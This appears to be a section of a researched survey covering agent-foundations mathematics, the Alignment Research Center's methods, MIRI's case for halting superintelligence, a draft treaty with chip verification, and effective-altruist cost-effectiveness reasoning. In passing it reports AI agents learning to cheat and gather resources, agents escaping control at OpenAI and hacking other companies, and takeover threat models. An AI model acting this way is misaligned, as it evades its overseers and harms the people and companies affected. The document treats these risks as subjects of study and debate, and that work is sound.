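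*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets a price for every share each day, and a price of 30 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a 30% probability. A slow process, like a community of mathematicians checking proofs, adds to a list of theorems.

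Traders are programs that look at the prices so far and place orders. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. It exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The possible gains and losses are those under every assignment of true and false that the theorems so far haven't ruled out. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it. Without the limit on losses, a gambler could double the stake after every loss and expect to come out ahead eventually.

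Suppose the market prices a sentence and its negation at 60 cents each. A trader who sells one share of each takes in $1.20 and will pay out $1, because exactly one of the two must be true, so the trader is certain to make 20 cents. If the market made errors of this size forever, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a market that meets the criterion must eventually stop making them.

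Many other properties follow from the same criterion. The prices become logically consistent in the limit. If nobody can predict distant digits of π efficiently, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. Prices can also come to reflect a pattern, such as a program only ever producing outputs in a certain range, long before anyone proves the individual cases.

The market can also price sentences about its own prices. One such sentence is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents it would be true and worth $1, so traders would buy, and at 60 cents it would be false and worthless, so they would sell. Over a series of such sentences, the price converges to 50 cents. The same approach lets a logical inductor trust its future beliefs more than its present ones without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

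Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. For any one trader, one can find prices at which it would make no trades. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one giant trader and sets each day's prices so that the giant trader would make no trades.

Nobody would run the logical induction algorithm on a real problem, because it uses computing power very inefficiently and has no way to decide which questions to work on. Its guarantees mostly concern the limit of infinite time, so its prices for any particular question could be absurd for the first trillion days without violating the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "ultimately impractical". Logical induction is still the clearest success of the 2014 agenda, because it replaced a long list of desired properties for reasoning under logical uncertainty with one condition that implies most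 of them.

### The four parts of "Embedded Agency"

In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI reorganized the open problems in a four-part illustrated essay, "Embedded Agency", which contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold a complete picture of it in his head and never has to think about himself as part of it. Emmy lives inside her world. She is smaller than it and made of the same parts, and it can change her. Most theories of rational choice describe an agent like Alexei, although every real agent is in Emmy's position.

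*Decision theory* concerns how Emmy can consider actions she won't take. Suppose she is a program choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note, and she reasons by proving statements about her own code. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if she is going to take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. A badly designed Emmy can prove this sentence and take the $5 because of it, which makes the condition false.

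*Embedded world-models* are models that have to fit inside the world they describe. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and needs that list to include the truth or something close to it. But Emmy can't store a complete description of a world that contains her own brain. She may also have to reason about other agents who are reasoning about her.

*Robust delegation* extends the 2014 problem of trust in successors. If Emmy builds a smarter machine or rewrites herself, she has to pass on her goals without being able to check the result. One danger is Goodhart's law, by which a measure tends to stop being a good one once someone optimises for it. For example, a school judged by test scores may teach little except the test.

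*Subsystem alignment* is about conflict within an agent. If Emmy searches for a good strategy by trying many small programs, she may select one that has goals of its own. Evolution similarly selected people for having children, but produced people who use contraception. The same concern applies to a trained AI model whose goal only coincided with its training target during training.

Demski and Garrabrant were trying to clear up confusion and didn't offer a design for a safe machine. Their work is therefore hard to judge from outside, because a field can become less confused without producing anything an engineer could use.

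### Private research and the break with MIRI

By the time the essay appeared, much of MIRI's staff was working on a separate programme, started in 2017, to find new ways of building AI whose reasoning people could understand from the outset, as an alternative to training neural networks. In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep new results private by default. He feared that publishing them could speed up dangerous AI, and he also wanted researchers to be able to think without explaining every step to outsiders.

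Two years later MIRI announced that this programme had largely failed. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope left in it to make it the institute's main effort. The announcement concerned only the private programme, and Garrabrant, Demski and others went on working on the older problems in agent foundations and publishing their results. The failure left MIRI without a technical plan its leaders believed in, and outsiders can learn little from it because most of the work is still unpublished.

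MIRI turned to policy and public communication, and in 2024 it parted ways with the agent foundations team. Its leaders had considered giving the team new topics, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding. A MIRI employee who was glad the research existed said that the leaders collectively didn't have enough hope in it to keep supporting it. Some LessWrong users found this puzzling, because if MIRI wanted the world to pause AI development, someone would have to use the extra time to solve these problems.

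Others thought independence might help, because funders who disliked MIRI's politics could still support the mathematics. So far it hasn't helped. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received only small sums, and most of the researchers had to apply for money individually.

AFFINE has since turned to teaching. In 2026 it held a month-long seminar for thirty people in a château in Bohemia, with Demski among the mentors. The organisers believe that funders push newcomers towards problems with quick, presentable answers. Halfway through the seminar, they told everyone to stop because participants were focusing too much on producing something to show. Participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, which is good evidence that they enjoyed it but doesn't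 show whether the research was good. AFFINE plans a second seminar in January 2027, then a longer fellowship and eventually a hub that could support several research organisations.

### New results on old problems

Progress has continued outside MIRI. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, who helped develop logical induction, published a general solution to the "grain of truth" problem. Agents who learn about each other need to start with a list of hypotheses that includes how the others really behave, but the others are also learners, so the list has to include agents who use the same list. They constructed such a list, which covers every computable strategy as well as the ideal learners themselves. Like logical induction, the result shows what is possible in principle, since a computer with unlimited time could approach the ideal behaviour but never compute it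 exactly.

Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy studied agents in worlds too complicated to model. In Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. The agent can then know some facts about its world and leave the rest unspecified. In 2025 the two proved limits on how much such an agent loses while learning, a kind of guarantee that logical induction mostly lacked.

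Newer groups are joining this work. Sequent brings together members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and of Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks change during training. Sequent wants much higher confidence in alignment than today's methods give, and hopes to reach it quickly by automating research. Demski has said that recent Claude models let him keep making progress, which earlier ones didn't.

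AFFINE's organisers draw a different lesson from the same models. They expect AI to keep getting better at clearly stated problems with checkable answers, and to remain much weaker where nobody has yet found the right way to state the problem. If they are right, formulating problems will become the scarce skill. Finding a criterion worth proving things about was likewise a large part of the achievement of logical induction.

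### The Alignment Research Center

The best-known mathematical programme still running is at the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021. *The New York Times* reported on it in November 2026, and Antena 3's Romanian retelling, *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, describes it as an organisation of only eight people with great influence in AI safety. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, mentions the organisation's reputation for being abstract even for a safety group.

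The centre studies neural networks rather than idealised agents, but it shares MIRI's view that testing is insufficient. A model might behave well in every test and still cause a disaster in one case in a billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of including such a case. The centre wants to estimate the probability of disaster from the network's internal numbers and train the network until the estimate is acceptably low.

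In 2025 the researchers adopted the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling, the method of running a network on many inputs and averaging the results. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* credits this goal for their fastest progress in years. Their central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network design has a "mechanistic" method for estimating a network's average behaviour that is at least as efficient as sampling, when the comparison is averaged over random networks of that design.

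Mike Winer, a physicist at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has defined "mechanistic" exactly. The guiding rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Winer illustrates it with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to +40, sampling gives an average of 40 / 1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimate assumes that the scores of all the unchecked numbers cancel out, which gives 40 / 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The mechanistic estimate is much closer to the truth, because the +1s and −1s very nearly balance across the whole range.

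A tiny neural network shows how the method works in practice. Take one artificial neuron that multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The sum then follows a bell curve with variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The average output is

5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

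Sampling would take about 10,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.03. In a deep network, the inputs to later layers no longer follow a perfect bell curve. The researchers therefore pass forward a longer list of numbers, called cumulants, that describe the shape of each layer's values, starting with the mean and variance.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports the main success so far. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning a factor of ten million, in some cases by more than 100 times. Its advantage grew as events became rarer, and a method for predicting disasters needs to work well on rare events. The Alignment Research Center has since opened a public contest to improve on the algorithms.

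These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training gives a network structure, and estimates that ignore it will be wrong. Winer writes that the centre doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to take this structure into account. The centre may also have to watch the whole of training, since most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a finished program so thoroughly that nobody could learn how it works by examining it.

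Real inputs are another difficulty. Winer thinks sampling is a safe way to learn about them because nature, unlike a trained model, hasn't been optimised to fool anyone. That assumption weakens as more of AI systems' input comes from other AI systems. The centre has also done little recent work on what behaviour the training should reward, which Winer calls the most neglected part of the plan.

David Matolcsi, who left the centre in early 2025, gives the full plan almost no chance of success. One of his objections is that some of what a model learns has no deeper explanation. "Obama" often follows "Barack" because of a fact about the world, so searching for a mathematical reason would be a waste of effort. Christiano expects the obstacles Matolcsi raised to be overcome.

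In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, splits the plan into two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be true, is that every surprising behaviour of a computation has a good explanation, much as a coin that lands heads 1,000 times in a row almost certainly has something wrong with it. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour.

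Christiano gives the centre about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. Winer is more pessimistic. Antena 3 reports that he puts the chance that people lose control of powerful AI within five years at about 50%, and the chance that the centre helps to prevent catastrophe at 1%. He tells visiting mathematicians that even a 1% chance makes the problem more important than anything else they could work on.

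Christiano thinks that if the centre's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months, because they are now testing a specific technical claim.

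## From alignment research to halting superintelligence

MIRI first changed its aim around 2003, from hastening smarter-than-human AI to making it safe, after Yudkowsky stopped assuming that a smarter machine would also be more moral. MIRI pursued this second aim for almost twenty years, which produced the mathematics described in the previous section. It then made the work a lower priority because its leaders no longer believed that anyone would finish it in time.

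### Giving up on a technical solution

On 1 April 2022, less than two years after MIRI's private research programme failed, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" in a post. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke, but its message was serious in claiming that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard.

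ChatGPT came out that November, and politicians who had never heard of the problem began to discuss extinction. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI therefore put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Because that hope was only relative, MIRI could have thought an agreement unlikely but still more likely than solving alignment in time.

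In November 2023, a few weeks before the change, MIRI's chief executive still described the institute to a US Senate forum as studying the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement*).

Many effective altruists welcomed the new strategy. One dissenter predicted that MIRI would fail at politics and discourage people from doing technical research, and that both outcomes would leave the world worse off.

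In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) worldwide, and argued that nothing less would work. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, MIRI believes the public is tired of cautious, market-tested messages and might respond to a blunt case.

### The argument of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

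Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares compared the title to a warning that a bus is about to go off a cliff. He said a tree might catch the bus, but the passengers should stop it before they argue about the odds. MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2024) makes much the same case.

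The first premise is that machines can become far more intelligent than people. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can be increased indefinitely. Any mind is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the argument only requires this progress to continue past the human level. That answers Pinker's point about a single quantity. His point about experiments still matters, because an AI that has to wait for them would gain power more slowly, and people would have longer to notice.

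The second premise is that nobody chooses a modern AI's goals. Engineers run a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can read a goal in those numbers or write one into them. Soares told Exame that these systems learn tendencies instead of following instructions. Training on hundreds of millions of hard problems reinforces whatever helps to solve them, including gathering resources and cheating.

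Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, thought this premise might support the opposite conclusion, because the most capable systems learn from human writing, which is full of human values. She also found it suspicious that Yudkowsky had already reached his conclusion in 2008, when he expected programmers to build AI by hand and doubted that neural networks would get far. A MIRI employee answered that the argument had never depended on the kind of AI, because aligning a powerful mind would be hard even if people understood every part of it, and training one that nobody understands makes it harder. The reply is consistent, but if the argument works for any kind of AI, the details of this kind can't add much support to it.

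The best recent evidence for the premise is a series of incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how agents escaped control inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. These cases make it hard to maintain that training reliably produces the intended goals, but they are weaker evidence about whether better training could.

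The third premise is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, even if it didn't hate people. It would want energy and materials for its own purposes, including some that people use, and, as Soares puts it, people would lose the competition. It might also kill them to prevent them from building a rival.

Critics think this step is too quick, because an AI could be unsafe without being lethal. It might win a conflict and still make a deal with the losers, or it might care about nothing and remain a tool. MIRI answers that such possibilities tend to prove implausible when examined. Even so, the claim that alignment is hard is not enough to justify the word "everyone" in the title.

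The fourth premise is that people get only one try. Soares says today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Safety methods that work on those systems may therefore stop working on the first system that could succeed, in which case nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book's theory can't be proved wrong, because it predicts that an AI will behave badly but also allows that one may behave well because it can't yet win. They are hardly neutral, since they run a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they open by remarking that their opponents accuse them of destroying the world. But they have found a real weakness, because a theory whose one decisive prediction is about an event with no survivors can't be tested in the usual way. Its defenders can test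 only the earlier steps, and the 2026 incidents provided such a test.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* made a narrower objection, that MIRI's argument depends on AI progress being extremely fast. If people had three years with AIs of roughly human ability before anything clearly superhuman arrived, the commenter argued, they could study those AIs and use them for alignment work, and whether AI would take over would become a much more complicated question. The commenter would have accepted the weaker conclusion that AI looks extremely dangerous and survival is uncertain.

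MIRI's researchers doubt the extra time would be enough. They argue that the first such AIs may not be clever enough to solve alignment, and that cleverer ones would be more dangerous to use. They also point out that the plan works only if those AIs are already aligned, or if people can get honest work out of AIs that aren't.

Much of the disagreement among people who work on alignment is about how likely disaster is. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026), Soares puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50%. MIRI's case for a halt doesn't depend on an estimate that high, because its governance researchers argue that even a 10% chance would justify one. At 10%, though, the drawbacks of a halt matter more, and so does whether a less drastic measure would remove most of the danger.

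The last premise is that governments can prevent all this. MIRI has a separate team working on how they could do it.

### Governance as a technical problem

A country that stops developing AI needs to know that its rivals have stopped too. MIRI's Technical Governance Team studies how countries could check this. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), compares four futures. In one, governments regulate lightly, much as they do today. In another, the United States races ahead with a national project. In a third, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The team considers all three unacceptably dangerous and prefers the fourth, "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments first build the means to stop dangerous AI work and then use them.

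Building an off switch raises questions that engineers can answer, such as how small a data centre an intelligence agency can find and whether an inspector can tell from outside what a chip is calculating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sorts the possible tools into six layers. The first is security features inside the chips, which could log what each chip has done. The next two are taps on the cables between chips and external sensors that measure quantities such as electric power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

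The outside devices could support an audit in which the operator of a data centre declares every job it has run. Inspectors repeat a random sample of these jobs on chips they trust, to check that the declarations are true. They also use the power meters to estimate how much computing the site did in total, to check that no jobs were left out. If the meters imply 100 units of work and the declared jobs add up to 80, the operator has to explain the missing 20, which could include a secret training run.

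*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that secure on-chip verification methods are at least two years away. Until then, countries would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. The study also concludes that tracking chips from the factory onward is more effective than searching for undeclared data centres later.

### The draft agreement

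In November 2025 four members of the team turned these ideas into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, a commentary on each, and precedents from arms control. The four describe their numbers as best guesses.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, because neither could usefully stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could admit other countries, and each member would have a veto. A technical body under the council would do the daily work. In an emergency its director could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

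The limits apply to the computation used in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developer reports it in advance, hands over code and data for inspection, and uses only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors on site must agree in writing |
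| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Banned |

Companies had already trained models with more computation than the top limit allows. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. People could keep using these models but could not improve them much.

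A second limit covers hardware. Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored building. Scher and colleagues chose 16 to fit the training limits. At a low-precision setting that suits AI, an H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job uses perhaps half of that:

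16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

10²² / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Someone cheating with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore reach the lower threshold in a week, but would need about two years, a hundred times as long, to reach the banned threshold.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, move it into a declared site if necessary, and give the technical body a register of locations and serial numbers. Owners would keep their property and could use it remotely. Police and regulators would use sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use and interviews with people who build data centres, while foreign inspectors watched.

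This works better for larger sites. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips. They expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, which is well above their own limit of 16.

New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared building, and countries outside the agreement would normally get none.

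At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras and power meters, and rerun computing jobs. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training an AI needs much faster connections than running a finished one, so slow cables would let people use existing AI but make it impractical to train a new one. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

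A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But every member of the Executive Council would have to approve, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of itself. The draft relies on each country's spies to make up for this.

### The ban on research

Limits on hardware would not last unless governments also limited research that reduces the computation AI needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two and 0.6 after three. Governments would then have to monitor individual computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

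The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Monitoring researchers is more feasible than it sounds, since the leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred may be essential.

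### Enforcement

Countries would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, Article XII would allow cyberattacks, seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities anywhere, including in countries that never signed. An attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues stated this clause openly because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. Governments would also find it the hardest clause to accept. The draft bases it on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but the charter grants that right "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters first, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

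The halt might last decades. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people should attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and would use the time to make people smarter first. Readers of the 2024 strategy update replied that the more ambitious ways of doing this, such as copying a mind into a computer, are many decades away.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful technology, end America's lead and hand governments powers they might abuse. But they argue that a superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would threaten freedom far more. They also suggest that the two powers could begin more gradually, with a joint declaration and a hotline, then warn each other before large training runs and accept stricter terms as trust grew.

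### Problems nobody has solved

The hardest violation to detect is one that needs few chips, such as a small group working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers. Satellites and power meters would detect little of this work, so the draft relies on whistleblowers and promises them protection and asylum.

It is also much easier to check that nobody is training a new AI than to check what people are doing with an old one. An existing AI could do banned research on chips whose owner had permission to run it. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this wasn't yet a serious problem, because it wasn't clear that AIs were good enough at research. That assumption soon became doubtful. In 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter stating that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research. The draft warns that checking could become impossible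 if governments waited too long.

The open letter from frontier lab employees asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Pacing development would take much the same tools as halting it, so MIRI's governance research could be useful to people who reject its conclusion that development should be halted.

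### MIRI in 2026

In 2026, MIRI tried to reach more of the public and more governments. It launched AI StopWatch, a channel where its writers and analysts publish AI news and commentary. It also compiled a memo, last updated on 13 October, of statements since 2017 by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures that show a willingness to cooperate on governing AI. These statements are only partial evidence against the common American objection that China would never agree to a halt, because a government can favour cooperation in speeches and still refuse to let inspectors into its data centres.

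Aaron Scher also wrote a statement for MIRI, and Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed it on the institute's behalf. Scher begins by recalling that MIRI has warned of extinction for more than two decades, and that people in policy have only recently become aware of the danger.

In November MIRI and the agency Don't Panic started an advertising campaign, donotaccept.ai, with plans for cinemas and for outdoor sites in New York. In the LessWrong post *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) complained that the campaign's video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone, and that it makes viewers feel extinction would be bad, which they already believed. Another user thought the advertisement was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea.

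### Donors ask for results

Nobody outside MIRI can say which of these users is right, and some donors want better evidence than opinions. During the 2025 fundraiser, one donor asked which of MIRI's projects had been great successes, how MIRI could tell, and which failures had been reasonable bets. They pointed out that other organisations with unusual or changing projects still answer such questions, and asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over those organisations.

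A MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations research and the book clear successes. The employee thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, but said it had produced essentially nothing. The employee said MIRI tries many odd things that each have a small chance of working, and doesn't want to limit itself to projects whose benefits are easy to demonstrate, so donors who want a specific, known result should give it less money.

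This honestly describes a high-risk strategy, but it doesn't measure cost-effectiveness. The evidence for the book's success is mostly about attention. MIRI reported that the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, that interviews with its authors drew millions of views, and that several members of Congress said it had affected their thinking. A donor can't tell from this how much more likely a halt has become. MIRI was aware of the gap, since it wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication work.

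The employee also said that MIRI's estimates of its projects' chances of success seem to be about right. Donors could check that claim if MIRI published its estimates before each project began.

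## Research on which problems matter most

A donor choosing between MIRI and a malaria charity has to compare two problems as well as two organisations. Effective altruists call research that compares problems "cause prioritisation". They think it matters because problems differ so much that a mediocre project on one may do more good than an excellent project on another.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

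Effective altruists usually judge a problem by its importance (how much good it would do to solve it), its tractability (how much difference more work would make) and its neglectedness (how little work it already receives). These words are vague enough to cause arguments, so people who want a number write them as ratios:

importance = good done / share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources

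neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

When the three are multiplied together, the share solved and the percentage increase both cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar.

Take an invented disease that costs people a million years of healthy life a year, and on which the world spends $10 million. Suppose that 10% more spending would get rid of 0.5% of the disease. Each percentage point of the disease is worth 10,000 healthy years, each 1% rise in spending removes 0.05 points, and a dollar raises spending by 0.00001%:

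10,000 × 0.05 × 0.00001 = 0.005 healthy years per dollar

That is $200 per healthy year. If the world already spent $40 million and a 1% rise still removed 0.05 points, a healthy year would cost $800.

The formula gives the value of the next dollar, so it is misleading when applied to large sums. In the example, each 1% rise in the budget buys the same progress, so each dollar does slightly less than the one before. Doubling the budget from $10 million to $20 million would remove about 3.5% of the disease (5 × ln 2), rather than the 5% that simple multiplication gives. The average cost of a healthy year would be about $290.

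Neglectedness is more misleading when returns are lumpy. If a disease needs a vaccine and the trial costs $50 million, another $1 million may achieve nothing until someone pays for the rest. Other problems get little money because earlier donors found that nothing worked. The arithmetic still holds as long as tractability means how much the next dollar would achieve. But people often score tractability by asking whether a problem is solvable, then add credit for neglectedness, which can put a hopeless problem near the top of the list.

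### A common unit

Comparing a vaccine with a pay rise requires a common unit, but ordinary dollars are ambiguous. One EA Forum user complained in *What does one dollar of value mean* that "X is worth $10,000" could mean that an altruist in charge of the whole world economy should pay that much for X, or only that effective altruists should.

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one unit as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everybody, so $1 for someone living on $500 a year counts as 100 units. A year of healthy life counts as 100,000 units. Studies have found that people would give up anything from six months' to ten years' income for a healthy year, so this figure is a choice from a wide range. The lowest estimate would make health grants look a quarter as cost-effective, and the highest would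 make them look five times as cost-effective.

The funder's example is a $350,000 grant for a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. The funder's staff estimated the chances that regulators would approve the scanner, use it and then get lead out of the paint market. Multiplying these chances gave a 0.16% cut in the world's harm from lead, worth about 2.3 billion units, or roughly 6,500 units per dollar. This calculation doesn't include neglectedness. The three ratios are most useful for deciding which problems to look into. Once a specific proposal exists, a funder can estimate its effect directly.

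A grant has to clear a cost-effectiveness bar, which depends on how much money the funder has. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the funder was lowering its bar from about 2,000 units per dollar to about 1,000, because it expected more money for global health in the coming years. The funder will now pay up to $100 for a healthy year instead of $50, which is still too little to cover the invented disease at $200.

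GiveWell had already lowered its threshold that year, from 8 times its benchmark to 6. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), this may allow about $90 million in grants that it would otherwise have turned down. By Coefficient's conversion, 1,000 of its units per dollar equals about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, so GiveWell's weakest grants, at 6 times, were doing about a third more good per dollar than Coefficient's weakest. A funder can then do more good by moving money to the better option until the last dollar does equal good in both places, and this was Coefficient's main reason for giving GiveWell so much more.

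### The price of a 1% chance of repealing the Jones Act

Dylan Matthews prices a 1% chance of repealing the Jones Act ten years early at $1.7 million. That price assumes a gain of 17 billion units for each year without the law and a bar of 1,000 units per dollar. It also depends on how many years earlier the repeal comes.

The bar is the easiest input to check. Before July it was 2,000, so the same chance would have been worth $850,000. The new bar doubled that value, although nothing about the law had changed.

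The figure of 17 billion units a year is much less certain. It would equal $17 billion if the gains went to people earning about $50,000. Gains to richer people count for less. A dollar is worth only 0.625 units to someone earning $80,000, so if the gains went to people at that income, the law would have to cost Americans about $27 billion a year to produce the same figure.

Published estimates vary widely. Truth on the Market's *Against the Jones Act* (2021) cites a 2019 OECD study in which repeal adds between $19 billion and $64 billion to domestic output. Matthews's $17 billion is slightly below that range. Narrower estimates are much smaller. The Daily World's *Century-old Jones Act is driving up consumer costs; repeal it* (2026), an opinion piece, cites consumer savings of $769 million a year on petroleum shipping and a cost to Puerto Rico of $1.4 billion a year. Together these come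 to about an eighth of Matthews's figure, though they cover only one kind of cargo and one island. If a dollar counts as one unit, the 1% chance would be worth $6.4 million on the highest of these estimates and about $220,000 on the two narrow ones together.

A natural experiment began in March 2026, when war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and the US government let foreign ships carry fuel between American ports. The Cato Institute's *The Jones Act Waiver by the Numbers* reports that 300 voyages moved more than 80 million barrels in about seven months without idling a single Jones Act tanker. Balsa also found that the American ships were fully employed. Henry replies in *The Case for the Jones Act* that some of them had waited months for work, and cites consultants who found that American ships could have handled nearly 90% of the diverted voyages in the first 60 days.

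Even if Cato is right, the number of barrels measures trade, not benefit. Eighty million barrels in seven months is about 137 million a year, which would be worth $1.4 billion at a generous gain of $10 a barrel. Most of the $17 billion would have to come from other cargo, including cargo that nobody ships today because the voyages cost too much. Matthews's argument relies on those missing voyages, which are the hardest part to measure. The experiment has also shrunk. The American Conservative's *It's Time to Reform the Jones Act* reports that the government switched to approving voyages case by case in August, after which foreign ships carried only nine energy cargoes up to October.

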